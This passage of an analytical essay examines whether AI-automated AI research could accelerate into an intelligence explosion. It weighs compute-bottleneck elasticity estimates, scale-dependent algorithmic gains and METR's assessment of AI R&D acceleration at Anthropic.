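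Competition may make this hard to sustain. Weston and Foerster acknowledge that the leading laboratories are aiming for self-improving AI despite knowing the risks. According to *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, each of them has publicly named AI agents that build their own successors as a milestone. A post reproduced with Naam's September essay reports that Noam Brown of OpenAI said AI's ability to do AI research is the company's top priority, ahead of making models that sell.

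Companies have a commercial reason to choose collaboration as long as it is the faster method. Once human involvement slows research, they have a commercial reason to reduce it. Under Amdahl's law, a laboratory that leaves people 10% of the work can become at most 10 times faster, while a rival that cuts their share to 2% can become up to 50 times faster. The more careful laboratory would need a reason to accept that disadvantage, or a rule that also bound its rival. Narayanan suggests that regulators focus on fully closed loops of AI self-improvement, which he considers a more important and more practical target than the amount of compute a company uses. Regulators would have to decide how much human involvement keeps a loop from being fully closed, since a company could keep people in the process who merely approve whatever the AI proposes.

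## Can more and better research labour replace experiments?

A laboratory has to test its ideas whether people or AI systems come up with them. Compute sceptics and believers in a software intelligence explosion disagree mainly about how many of those tests extra thinking could replace. Both sides relied on evidence from factories until Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu gathered data on AI companies. Their paper, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, gives a first estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, for frontier companies.

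### What companies bought as computing got cheaper

Nobody can observe σ directly, but it can be inferred from how companies react to changing prices. Between 2014 and 2024, computation became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay. A company that wants the most research for its money will then use more compute per researcher, and σ measures how much more:

ln(K/L) = constant + σ ln(w/r)

Here K is research compute, L is the number of researchers, w is their pay and r is the price of a unit of computation. If pay rises tenfold relative to the price of computation, the company's compute per researcher grows about 3-fold when σ is 0.5, 10-fold when σ is 1 and 100-fold when σ is 2. When σ is above 1, compute takes a growing share of the research budget even as it gets cheaper relative to pay.

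Whitfill and Wu assembled 27 company-years of data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, 11 of them from DeepMind. The staff counts come from a commercial database that does not separate researchers from other employees. Pay figures come from company accounts for DeepMind and for OpenAI's early years, and otherwise from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. They priced computation at the rental rates of the chips each company was probably using.

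With raw compute as the input, they estimated σ at 2.58, which would make labour and compute strong substitutes. When they instead used the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, measured as research compute divided by training compute, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the number of experiments also grows. Allowing for guesswork in the data roughly doubles the margins of error, but the first estimate still stays above 1 and the second below it.

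The same data can yield opposite answers because a unit of computation got cheaper while a near-frontier experiment got more expensive. Suppose computation becomes ten times cheaper relative to pay, the size of a company's training runs and its research compute both grow a thousandfold, and its staff grows tenfold. Compute per employee rises 100-fold in response to a tenfold fall in its relative price, so σ is 2. But a near-frontier experiment now takes a thousand times as much computation, so it costs 100 times as much relative to pay. The company can run only as many of these experiments as before, or a tenth as many per employee. That is a tenfold fall in response to a hundredfold rise in price, so σ is 0.5.

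The gap between the two versions survived most of the checks that Whitfill and Wu ran:

| Data or method | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Correcting for other causes of higher pay | 2.77 | 0.13 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

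They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but the last row puts the raw-compute estimate just below 1, which implies that labour and compute are complements. But in the CES formula with equal weights, an elasticity of 0.89 still lets research speed up about 325-fold before it reaches the ceiling.

The main weakness is the figure for research compute. Whitfill and Wu relied on one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. Both estimates would be unaffected if the true ratio was different but constant, but could be wrong if it changed. The correct estimates would be closer together if the ratio fell and further apart if it rose.

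The assumption is especially damaging for the near-frontier version, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge, because it holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant for a decade. Training compute then appears on both sides of the equation, leaving only the number of staff to explain. The estimate of about zero means little more than that headcount did not vary with relative prices among companies and years with similar training compute.

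The ratio also differs sharply from Denain and Wu's estimate for OpenAI in the same year, which implies that research compute was about nine times training compute rather than a third of it. The two sources probably define research and training compute differently.

Whitfill and Wu see advantages in each version. The data for raw compute are better, but adding training compute to the equation changed the result enormously, which should not have happened if that version were correct. Both also co-wrote Cunningham and colleagues' 2026 paper, which calls the findings inconclusive. Whitfill and Wu's study also treats all staff as equally able, so it can only estimate the effect of having more researchers, not better or faster ones.

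### Three conditions for an explosion

The elasticity matters so much because it determines how strong the returns to research must be for progress to keep accelerating. In Whitfill and Wu's model, software improves at the rate

dA/dt = θA^φ F(K, L)^λ

where A is the quality of the algorithms, θ is a constant, and F is the CES formula for combining research compute K with labour L. The exponent λ again allows for duplicated work, and φ, which describes how past progress affects new progress, equals 1 − β in Ord's growth equation. As in that equation, the AI workforce grows in proportion to A while compute stays fixed.

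| Elasticity | Condition for explosive growth | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| σ > 1 | φ + λ > 1 | The AI workforce grows fast enough to outpace the rising difficulty of finding ideas |
| σ = 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 | The same, but labour counts only for its share of the research input, 1 − γ |
| σ < 1 | φ > 1 | Proportional gains get easier to find as software improves |

When σ is below 1, fixed compute puts a ceiling on F, so growth can keep accelerating only if past discoveries make new ones easier. But then a constant number of human researchers would already have been enough for an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

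The result depends heavily on the elasticity, σ. Davidson and Houlden's central values are 0.6 for λ and 0.25 for β, which makes φ 0.75. If σ is above 1, the sum is 1.35, comfortably over the threshold. If σ is 1 and labour makes up half of the research input, the sum is 1.05. If σ is below 1, only φ counts, and 0.75 is below the threshold.

The weight on compute can also change the conclusion. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate that compute accounts for about two-thirds of leading companies' research spending. At σ = 1, that cuts the returns to labour by two-thirds, which would put all their central estimates of r below 1. In the example above, the sum would fall from 1.05 to 0.95.

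These conditions describe the long run. A laboratory that meets none of them could still make several years' progress in one year before slowing down.

### Innovations that pay off only at scale

Near-frontier experiments matter because smaller ones sometimes give the wrong result. The benefit of an innovation can depend on how much computation goes into the training run.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an estimate that better algorithms had made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took a small Transformer, changed one component at a time back to an older version, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same result. Most components improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped, so the measured improvement over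 an LSTM, the older design, was 7.9-fold rather than the 21.7-fold obtained by multiplying the individual gains. Even with published estimates for changes the team had not tested, the total gain was less than 100-fold.

They then trained both designs at several sizes, the largest with about 29 million parameters. Epoch AI's figures for the Transformer's growing advantage came from an earlier version of these experiments. In the latest version, the advantage rises from about 8-fold for an easy target to 29-fold for a harder one. The Transformer's later refinements showed no such pattern and helped about equally at every size. Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the compute budgets typical of notable models in 2023, about 10^22 operations:

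| Change | Estimated gain in efficiency at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early Transformer | 352 times |
| A better balance between model size and amount of training text | 3.7 times |
| Other changes | 2.6 times |
| All together | about 3,360 times |

The two changes whose benefits grow with scale account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which produced the 22,000-fold figure, had attributed only about 20% to the Transformer, but cautioned that this could be too low if the Transformer also made it easier to use more compute.

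If Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of what looks like a steady flow of inventions came from using a few inventions in ever larger training runs. They give the example of a company that builds one modern type of model year after year with a growing budget. Its algorithms seem to improve by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but show no improvement when compared with an ordinary Transformer.

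The extrapolation is long, and nobody has put much effort into tuning large LSTMs. The two changes would still account for most of the gain if the measured difference between the trends were off by 25% in either direction. But their total is a factor of 6.5 short of the figure it was meant to explain, and the team ran no experiments on training data or post-training methods.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates how much algorithmic efficiency would have improved if training compute had not grown. It uses an earlier version of the study, which extended the trends to 2025 and found a 21,400-fold gain since 2017. With every run held at 10^18 operations, the gain is 155-fold, so efficiency doubles about every 13 months instead of every 7. A slowdown of that size brought r down to about 1.05, and even the slower pace comes almost entirely from the Transformer.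 The true slowdown could be larger, because Gundlach and colleagues counted mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, as a constant twofold gain. Two other studies cited by Forethought found gains of 7-fold and 20-fold in large runs, still growing with scale.

### What small tests miss

In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest essay for Epoch AI, Josephson (2025) reached a similar conclusion from a review of published models and a few experiments. Three improvements that work at any size together made training a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2 3.5 times more efficient. Advances that need scale can increase efficiency by 10 to 50 times or more, and Josephson guesses that they account for about 99% of the historical gain. However, nearly all the examples his team found were the Transformer and its derivatives, and they classified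 many advances from the literature without testing them at several sizes.

A method whose advantage grows with scale can still look good in a small test. The Transformer was already about 8 times more efficient than the LSTM in Gundlach and colleagues' easiest comparison, so a laboratory with very little compute would have noticed the advantage. One small test would not have shown how much that advantage would grow, but a series of small tests at different sizes could have revealed the trend.

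Small tests can mislead researchers about what will work at large scale. Multi-query attention reduces the memory a language model needs. When it appeared in 2019, researchers saw little benefit because they tested it mostly on small models, which had memory to spare. It later became important for large ones. Conversely, Epoch AI's 2026 review quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale.

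Small experiments once led researchers to a bad rule for balancing model size against the amount of training text. In 2020, they recommended that developers use most of any extra compute for bigger models. Later researchers attributed the error partly to the small size of the training runs behind the rule. Following it did almost no harm at the scales where it had been tested, but more and more as models grew. A very large workforce of AI researchers with only small experiments might make the same kind of mistake, though it might also notice sooner that the tests were too small.

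In 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with far less compute than Meta used for Llama 3.1. The final training run took about 2.8 million GPU-hours, while Llama 3.1 took about 31 million on more powerful chips. Josephson points out that DeepSeek's most effective methods work best at scale. The company therefore still needed a very large training run to benefit from them.

Scale may matter less if progress comes from better data. In the Epoch AI review, Anson Ho argues that most of the recent gains probably came from better data, because companies now filter their training text heavily and use models to write more of it. In one early case, a small model learned from a larger one and kept 97% of its ability with 3% of the training compute. This is weaker evidence about the frontier, since the larger model has to exist first. But AI also improved in the year before the review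 without much growth in training compute, and Ho thinks better data explains this more easily than scale does.

Ho makes two corrections to earlier forecasts of an explosion. Software has probably improved faster than those forecasts assumed, which raises the estimated returns to research several-fold. But some of the gains attributed to researchers came from larger training runs, which lowers the estimate again. Ho ended up thinking an explosion was less likely than before, and puts the chance of a 100,000-fold software gain in one year at about 15%, within Davidson's range of 10–40% for a similar event.

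Forethought's note adds that discoveries that depend on scale could also make a later explosion more likely. If each level of compute makes new methods useful, a laboratory with runs of 10^32 operations might find many that nobody could have found at 10^27. Past progress would then be weak evidence either for or against an explosion.

### Did progress slow as near-frontier experiments became rarer?

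Davidson answered the sceptics by arguing that efficiency gains reduce the compute each experiment needs. In Whitfill and Wu's model, this would remove the bottleneck completely. If A doubled, the number of experiments and the number of AI researchers would both double, and so would F, whatever the elasticity. The condition for an explosion becomes φ + λ > 1 even when σ is below 1, because neither input is scarce any longer.

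In the near-frontier version, more efficient software does not increase the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory can run. That number is the ratio of the effective compute available for experiments to the effective compute of the largest training runs, and better software raises both by the same proportion. A laboratory could get around this by not training more capable models for a while. It would instead train models of the same ability with less and less compute and use the compute it saves to run more experiments. That works only if what it learns from those models also applies to the more capable one it wants to build later.

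In Forethought's note on compute bottlenecks, Davidson also replies that the sceptical argument doesn't fit the past ten years. The largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can now run far fewer near-frontier experiments. If the number of these experiments limited progress, algorithms should have improved more slowly, but they didn't. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth rates that support the premise that experiments have become scarcer. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year and the stock of chips about 3.3-fold, which would cut the possible number of near-frontier experiments by between a sixth and a third every year.

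Josephson accepts that progress kept up while experiments shrank relative to the frontier, but doubts the lesson drawn from this. Leading laboratories call an experiment small if it uses dozens or hundreds of H100 chips, which is tiny next to a full training run but enormous by the standards of a few years ago. Experiments of this size may be large enough to show which methods benefit from scale. On this account, progress kept up because experiments were growing in absolute terms.

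Gundlach and colleagues' results also weaken Davidson's reply. If much of the measured progress came from using old inventions in larger runs, it would have continued for a while even if researchers had been making fewer discoveries. In that case, steady improvement is poor evidence that researchers didn't need the experiments they lacked.

The past decade is evidence against the strictest sceptical view, that the number of near-frontier experiments alone determines the pace of progress. But it can't show what would happen if the stock of chips were fixed, because neither training runs nor mid-sized experiments have ever stopped growing for long.

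Much then depends on how small a useful experiment can be. Whitfill and Wu represent this with a number, x, which is 1,000 if researchers can draw reliable conclusions from experiments a thousandth of the size of the largest runs. A constant x doesn't affect their conditions, but AI researchers who got steadily better at extrapolating would keep raising x, and so would replace experiments with thought. The illustrative cluster, limited to one experiment a day at 1% of the size of its final training run, could run ten a day at 0.1% and a thousand a day at 0.001%. Even the smallest of these would use 10^22 operations, about as much as a notable model's whole training run in 2023.

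### An experiment to measure the bottleneck

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies give teams random amounts of research labour and experiment compute, then compare how much progress each team makes. This would be the most direct test. Random assignment would remove the main problem with the company data, which is that pay, chip prices, staff and training runs were all changing together.

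The differences between teams would have to be large. The CES formula, with equal weights on labour and compute, gives these speeds for a team whose compute stays the same:

| Research labour | Speed if σ = 0.5 | Speed if σ = 1 | Speed if σ = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.47 |
| 10 times | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 10 | 35 |

A company would learn almost nothing from doubling the labour, since ordinary differences between teams would hide a gap between 1.33 and 1.47. The same problem affects the cheapest alternative Cunningham and colleagues propose, which is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. Few companies could give a team 100 times as many people, but a company could give it 100 times as many AI researchers, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour to make the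 trial cheaper. A trial with AI researchers would also be closer to the situation forecasters care about, as long as the AI systems could do most of the work.

Such a trial would still need to test whether the teams' discoveries hold up at scale. Ho and Whitfill propose separate experiments on how well methods that work in small training runs carry over to large ones. A company could combine the two ideas by limiting some teams to very small tests, allowing others much larger ones, and then trying every team's best methods in the same large run. If the teams with small tests did nearly as well, the sceptics' case would be much weaker.

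Ho and Whitfill doubt that experiments alone will settle the dispute. Testing a method at the frontier takes as much compute as a frontier training run, and only a few companies have that much. They also suggest a check that needs less compute: seeing whether past software advances came mostly from the laboratories with the most compute or repeatedly from the same researchers.

AI companies probably already have some of the evidence. In Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast episode from November, James Tillman and Tom Davidson discuss the case for AI companies publishing the data that would settle these questions. A company that routinely tries ideas on small models before scaling them up could report how often the results held at 100 times the size, without revealing the ideas themselves.

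## How much AI already speeds up AI research

Anthropic has let one outside group, METR, examine evidence of this kind. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Doubling the overall pace of progress takes a much larger gain in research labour, so the finding is also evidence about how much AI helps researchers and how much compute limits progress.

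### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work. METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts of a future model's performance, among other things, according to its own list, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). It did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

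The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), by a forum user who redrew METR's chart, puts the new rate at 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15.

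METR's overall judgement is less precise than the confidence interval. It thinks a doubling is likely on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised by a factor closer to 1.3 or 3. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the team reached this conclusion, based on other evidence as well as benchmarks.

### How firm is the doubling?

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, but METR's assumptions affect the estimate more. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR assumed task difficulty is distributed, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

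The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR offers two explanations. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or other companies may have tuned their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case the comparison across developers is misleading instead.

It also matters whether progress jumped once or became permanently faster. One unusually good model could cause a jump even if AI were not speeding up AI research. Among publicly released models, a jump at Mythos, Anthropic's largest model family, could explain most of the gain. The unreleased models make that explanation less plausible, and adding the newest of them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. But dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits well. If that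 is right, the lasting acceleration is smaller than the headline figure.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

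Better training methods are another possible explanation. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of AI capability, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Their scores rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. However, the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, well inside METR's baseline period, so the switch to them cannot explain all of the later acceleration.

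Outsiders cannot check the rest of the argument, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redacted evidence includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show competitors how to go faster.

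Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, whose model translates a fourfold increase in researcher productivity into an overall acceleration of about 1.75x, had expected only 1.15x to 1.3x this year. METR's judgement is more credible because its team does not seem to have been looking for a large effect, although the benchmark scores alone would still be consistent with a much smaller acceleration.

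### Anthropic's threshold

The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safety precautions to what its models can do, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out its two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research.
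- AI's automation of research is a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. It was less definite in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private version.

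METR published its assessment and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on the same day. The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but was not part of the project, read the assessment as showing that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by October.

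Early in November, Anthropic wrote in its filing for a stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than what it had observed from current models. Expected acceleration is enough to meet the threshold under the policy, so the announcement does not show whether observed progress had doubled.

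### From doubled progress to a tenfold uplift

Cotra works backwards from METR's finding to estimate how much AI must be helping researchers.

1. **From overall progress to software progress.** AI did not speed up the growth of training compute. If software normally accounts for two-thirds of progress, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast to double the total, since ⅔ × 2.5 + ⅓ = 2. If it accounts for half, it has to improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, because the overall acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.
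2. **From software progress to labour.** Cotra gives labour and experiment compute equal weight in a Cobb–Douglas function, so the speed of software progress rises with the square root of labour. To go 2 to 3 times as fast, a company needs 4 to 9 times the labour.
3. **From the first months to now.** Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour uplift has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. Cotra's estimate for today is therefore higher, at perhaps 10.

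A rough calculation shows how large the third step could be. Suppose algorithmic efficiency normally triples each year, and research has gone 2.5 times as fast for six months. Efficiency is then about 2.3 times what it would otherwise have been. With Davidson and Houlden's central value of 0.25 for β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, each further proportional gain takes about 1.23 times as much research. Because progress rises only with the square root of labour, the required uplift grows by a factor of 1.23², from 6.3 to about 9.5.

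Cotra stresses that a tenfold uplift would be worth more than a tenfold increase in staff. It would be as if every researcher did everything ten times faster, including thinking and reading. She doubts that any amount of hiring could have sped up Anthropic's research this much. She also calls the estimate very uncertain, and each step adds to the uncertainty. If overall acceleration is 1.3, METR's lower figure, and software accounts for two-thirds of progress, the second step gives an uplift of only about 2.1.

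### What the doubling implies about the compute bottleneck

Cotra's second step assumes that ρ, which sets how easily labour can replace compute, is zero. If compute were a tighter bottleneck, Anthropic's researchers would have needed more help from AI to reach the same speed. The next table applies the CES formula to a range of speeds, with equal weights on labour and compute and with experiment compute growing at its old rate. This calculation is not Cotra's, and it leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

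| Speed of software progress | Labour needed at ρ = 0 | At ρ = −0.2 | At ρ = −0.4 | At ρ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 times | 4.5 times | 5.2 times | Out of reach |
| 2.5 times | 6.3 times | 7.7 times | 11 times | Out of reach |
| 3 times | 9 times | 12 times | 22 times | Out of reach |
| 5 times | 25 times | 55 times | 1,700 times | Out of reach |

If software progress has become 2.5 times as fast, the labour uplift is about 6 with no ceiling (ρ = 0) and about 11 with the ceiling of 5.7 that the manufacturing estimate implies (ρ = −0.4). Nobody can measure uplift well enough to tell which figure is right, so today's acceleration is compatible with both views. The views differ much more about further acceleration, because going from 2.5 to 5 times the original speed would take 4 times as much labour at ρ = 0 and about 160 times as much at ρ = −0.4. With software accounting for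 two-thirds of progress, a ceiling of 5.7 on software acceleration would limit overall acceleration to about 4.1.

METR's finding conflicts only with the tightest bottlenecks, such as ρ = −1, where software could never reach even twice its old speed. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes that the finding rules out the strongest bottleneck views he has seen economists endorse, but leaves room for a bottleneck that appears somewhat later. He always thought a later bottleneck more plausible, and he updated only slightly on this question. He adds that the finding cannot show how fast algorithms would improve if training runs stopped getting larger, since they were still growing throughout.

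Davidson's conclusion assumes that only labour grew faster than before. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but experiment compute is a separate input, and a company has good reason to give its researchers more chips when they have far more ideas to test. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that Anthropic would have scaled up its research compute in proportion to the uplift from AI. It uses Greenblatt's model, which gives labour an exponent of 0.55 and research compute an exponent of 0.45. If both inputs grew by the same factor, labour would account for 55% of their combined effect. Applying that share to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI.

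This would also change the estimate of uplift. In Greenblatt's model, a 2.5-fold gain in software progress takes about 5.3 times the labour if research compute stays on trend, but only 2.5 times if compute rises along with labour. Even a strict compute bottleneck would then be compatible with METR's finding, because compute would have grown too.

Full proportional growth is probably too much to assume, because it means that research compute reached 2.5 times its normal trend in a year when chips were scarce and rental prices were rising. Anthropic could have taken chips from training or from customers, but it would have given up the value of those uses, and the more valuable they were, the less of the scale-up would have been worthwhile. The uplift needed in Greenblatt's model is therefore likely between 2.5 and 5.3, before any allowance for harder ideas. Published data on how Anthropic's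 experiment compute grew over the year would narrow the range considerably.

### What researchers believe about their own speed

Cotra noticed that her tenfold estimate is close to what Anthropic's staff reported in October, when they said that the company's best internal model had sped up their personal work about 12-fold on average. This is weak support for her estimate because the staff figure comes from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

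In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised a more formal staff survey, finding that it provided little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. METR's earlier research had shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

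In the best-known trial, from early 2025, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on 246 tasks done by 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. METR (2026) has since described new data on how AI speeds up developers. The slowdown was measured with an older generation of tools, but the developers' misjudgment is still relevant because it shows that even experienced people can get the direction of the effect wrong.

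AI can speed up a task by much more than it raises the value of someone's work. METR (2026) therefore asked 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 how much more value they created with AI, rather than how much longer the same tasks would have taken without it. For example, a researcher using AI may take minutes to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken days by hand. Nobody would have spent days on the dashboard, so the gain in value is much smaller than the speed-up. The uplift in research could therefore be far lower than a 12-fold average speed-up across such tasks.

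Random assignment avoids the problem of self-reports. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly assigned each participant either Opus 4.6 or Fable 5, a newer Anthropic model. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the results that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

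That figure measures the gain from one AI model to another, so it should be lower than the gain over working without AI. People with Fable 5 would be ten times as fast as unaided people on this task only if Opus 4.6 already made them about 5.6 times as fast. Anthropic's best internal model in October may also have been better than Fable 5. The task had a single measure of success, running time. A trial with the same design that also covered choosing experiments and interpreting unclear results would be a better guide to research as a whole.

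### What eight times as much code implies

The speedup can be checked against output, which does not depend on anyone's impressions. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain, because the figure is based on lines of code, regardless of quality. In a METR note from July, Thomas Kwa asked what uplift the figure would imply for researchers who spend only part of their time on code.

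Kwa's starting assumption is that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. In a Cobb–Douglas function, the uplift is then 8^0.5, or about 2.8. He also tried versions in which code can replace other work more or less easily. The answer hardly changes across a wide range of elasticities, because researchers shift their time in response:

| Elasticity between coding and other work | Coding speed-up needed to explain 8 times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
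|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 |
| No limit | 4 times | Nearly 100% | 4 |

In the first row, researchers need little extra code, so they spend most of their time on other work. They would write eight times as much code only if AI had made coding extraordinarily fast. In the last row, code can replace anything else, so they spend all their time coding, and a fourfold gain in coding speed is enough to produce eight times as much code. Kwa's method therefore doesn't need a precise value for the elasticity, which is its main advantage.

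The estimate does assume that the new code is as useful as the old. In METR's early trial, developers who could use AI wrote an estimated 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines per task. Dividing the eightfold increase in code by the middle estimate of 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold increase and lowers the uplift to about 2.1. Researchers also use AI to write code that they would not have bothered to write by hand. A colleague of Kwa's suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that half of it might have very little value, which would leave 2.7 times as much useful code and an uplift of about 1.6. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much of the growth, because output per person rose from 2.5 to 8 times the old level within half a year, when AI was already writing most of the code.

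Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, though others at METR disagree with him. Cotra's figure of 10 is much higher, but it is for October and covers all research work, while Kwa used data from the spring and counted only the gain from coding agents. If AI had also made the other half of the job three times as fast, Kwa's starting figure of 2.8 would become 4.9.

The evidence fits an uplift of roughly 3 to 10 better than the figure of 12 from staff polls. The lower end requires either an overall acceleration below 2 or a large increase in experiment compute. The upper end requires AI to help a great deal with research tasks other than coding, where direct evidence is scarce. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and now try many more. This suggests that faster coding can improve the rest of the research by letting people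 test more ideas, though more tests do not guarantee more discoveries.

### Can the acceleration sustain itself?

A speed-up of two, or even ten, does not reveal whether AI progress will keep getting faster. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI alone is enough to keep capabilities improving ever faster, with no growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. In their basic model, algorithmic efficiency accelerates in this way if

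ε₁ + ε₂ε₃ > 1

Each ε is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%:

- **ε₁** is how much the rate of discovery rises when existing algorithms get 1% better, with no change in AI's help. It equals 1 − β in Ord's growth equation and is below 1 if proportional gains get harder to find.
- **ε₂** is how much the rate of discovery rises when AI becomes 1% more capable.
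- **ε₃** is how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms get 1% better.

The product ε₂ε₃ is the strength of the feedback loop between algorithms and AI. If ε₁ is 0.75, the product has to exceed 0.25 to meet the condition. A shortage of experiment compute, human judgement or data would lower ε₂ as progress continued, so a loop could meet the condition for a while and then stop.

To compare this with data, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026, they estimated that the condition holds if each extra point raises research productivity by at least 15%. Based on the uplift that AI engineers report, they estimated that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared. Ten points would multiply productivity by 4 at 15% per point, and by 2.4 at 9%. They call the calculation back-of-the-envelope, and think the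 gain per point has been rising.

METR's finding two months later does not clearly change this conclusion. Anthropic's models gained about 29 points in the year to October. If these points are comparable with Epoch AI's, a return of 9% a point would have multiplied research productivity by about 12, and a return of 15% by about 58. Cotra's tenfold uplift implies a return of roughly 8% a point if AI gave researchers no help at the start of the year, and less if it was already helping them. Tadepalli's argument would lower the return further, to about 3% a point for a 2.5-fold uplift.

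Cotra's assessment makes the 9% estimate more credible because it started from measured progress and arrived at a similar return, whereas Cunningham and colleagues relied on engineers' reports. But neither figure is precise, and the 15% threshold depends on uncertain estimates of how quickly ideas get harder to find. Modest errors in both the estimated return and the threshold could mean that the loop's actual return is above the threshold.

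Davidson sees stronger evidence of a feedback loop, which he breaks into three links: from capability to research labour, from labour to total research effort, and from effort back to capability. He now thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate rise in the index brought a large rise in labour. He changed his mind less about the other two and still considers the outcome uncertain, though some forecasters treat the doubling as the start of a runaway process.

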